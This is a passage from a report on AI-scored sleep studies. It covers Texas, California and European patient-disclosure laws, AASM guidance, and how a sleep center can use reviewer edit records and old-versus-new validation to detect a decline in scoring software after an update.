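Lawyers describe the duty to review slightly differently. HCH Lawyers' *New Texas Laws Require AI Disclosure in Healthcare* advises that practitioners must document their review. The statute requires the review but leaves the details to the board's standards. A short entry like those above would be sensible on either reading.

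The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $5,000 for each negligent violation and $25,000 for each knowing one. Licensing agencies can discipline those who break the law three or more times. SB 1188 also requires health care providers to keep electronic health records physically in the United States or its territories, even when a cloud company stores them. A Texas center that uploads recordings for scoring should therefore ask where the scoring vendor's servers are.

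A second Texas law, House Bill 149, took effect in January 2026. According to TMLT's *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules*, guidance from a medical liability insurer, it also requires health care providers to tell patients or their guardians about their use of AI. Except in an emergency, they must do so no later than the day the service begins. JD Supra's *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients* says violations can lead to professional discipline and civil penalties. For a sleep study, the simplest way to comply is to tell the patient before the technologist attaches the electrodes.

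California's AB 3030, in force since 2025, is narrower. It covers messages that generative AI writes about a patient's clinical information, unless a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed them. It doesn't cover sleep-stage labels, but it could cover an AI-written letter explaining the results if no such provider reviewed it before it was sent.

European disclosure rules also vary. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act has required that people be told when they are interacting directly with an AI system, but patients in a sleep study don't interact directly with the scoring software. Italy requires disclosure whenever AI is used in a patient's care, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*. The same review recommends telling patients when AI meaningfully influences a diagnosis, without asking them to sign separately for every background algorithm.

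The AASM's advice is more specific about what manufacturers should disclose than about what patients should be told. In the academy's 2020 position statement, Goldstein, Berry and colleagues expect manufacturers to disclose whom a program is meant for, whose recordings they used to develop it and how it handles faulty signals. In the 2025 update, Oks and colleagues call for transparency in general terms. AASM podcast guests who worked on the update discussed whether patients need to know about AI in their care and how specific the disclosure must be. Accredited centers must already give patients accurate, easily understood information about their care, and let them read their records and request corrections. These duties don't mention software, but they are a reason to tell patients about it.

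*Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* reports that patients rarely learn when AI has contributed to a finding, and argues that those who are told are better placed to ask questions, seek a second opinion and report errors. If a sleep report said that software had scored the study, a man with an AHI of 14.8 who still falls asleep at his desk could reasonably ask who checked the count.

A center could tell a patient: "Software will score your sleep recording. A sleep technologist will check the scoring, and a sleep physician will review the recording before we give you the result." It should say this only if it is true. A center that checks only the doubtful parts of the recording should say so.

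### Using edit records to detect a decline

Edit records can also help a center notice when an update has made its software worse. For each study, the center needs the automated AHI, the final AHI, the number of events reviewers added and deleted, and the software version. It should count additions and deletions separately, because adding ten events and deleting ten others would leave the AHI unchanged and hide 20 errors.

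Suppose reviewers raised the AHI by an average of 0.8 in the 200 studies before an update and by 2.6 in the 50 studies after it. The center can estimate the uncertainty of the difference between the two averages with

difference ± 1.96 × √(s₁² ÷ n₁ + s₂² ÷ n₂)

where s is the standard deviation of the changes and n is the number of studies in each period. If both standard deviations are 3.0, the result is 1.8 ± 0.9, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The new version is probably missing more events, unless the patients or the reviewers have changed too. A hospital with 750 patients a year would have its 50 studies in about three and a half weeks.

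Edits to hypopneas and arousals deserve the closest attention because they helped most in the Singapore study, *Benchmarking performance of an automatic polysomnography scoring system*.

A steady number of edits is weaker evidence that nothing has changed. If the software misses ten events a night and the reviewer finds 60 percent of them, she adds six and leaves out four. If an update raises the misses to 15 and she becomes less careful, finding only 40 percent, she still adds six but leaves out nine. The number of edits is the same, but the final AHI for a 6.5-hour night has fallen by about 0.8. This is a realistic danger. When Sleep Review surveyed its readers about autoscoring, their greatest concern was that staff would rely too heavily on the automatic results, and their second was that staff would review the raw data less.

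A center therefore also needs some scoring by people who haven't seen the software's labels. The quarterly agreement checks can supply it if the technologists score those epochs from scratch. The best way to test an update is to run the old and new versions on perhaps 30 stored recordings that technologists have already scored this way. The patients and human labels are the same for both versions, so any difference comes from the software or its settings. The center would have to do this before it loses access to the old version, and may need the company's help. Goldstein and colleagues expect manufacturers to help centers evaluate how well software works in their own laboratories.

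The center should decide in advance how large a decline it will accept. It could follow the procedure the AASM already requires for other quality measures, in which the director reviews the results every quarter, compares them with a minimum and plans how to correct any shortfall. AASM's *Keeping a healthy degree of AI skepticism* recommends asking which errors are most harmful, and for sleep apnea those are usually the errors that change a patient's treatment. The center may therefore want to respond faster when reviewers move more patients across an AHI of 15 than when they make more edits to N1.

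If the new version misses events, the center can return to the old one or have technologists score breathing by hand until the company fixes the problem. It also has to find the patients whose studies the faulty version scored. If every report names the version, the center can find them with a single search and start with those whose AHI was just below a cut-off.
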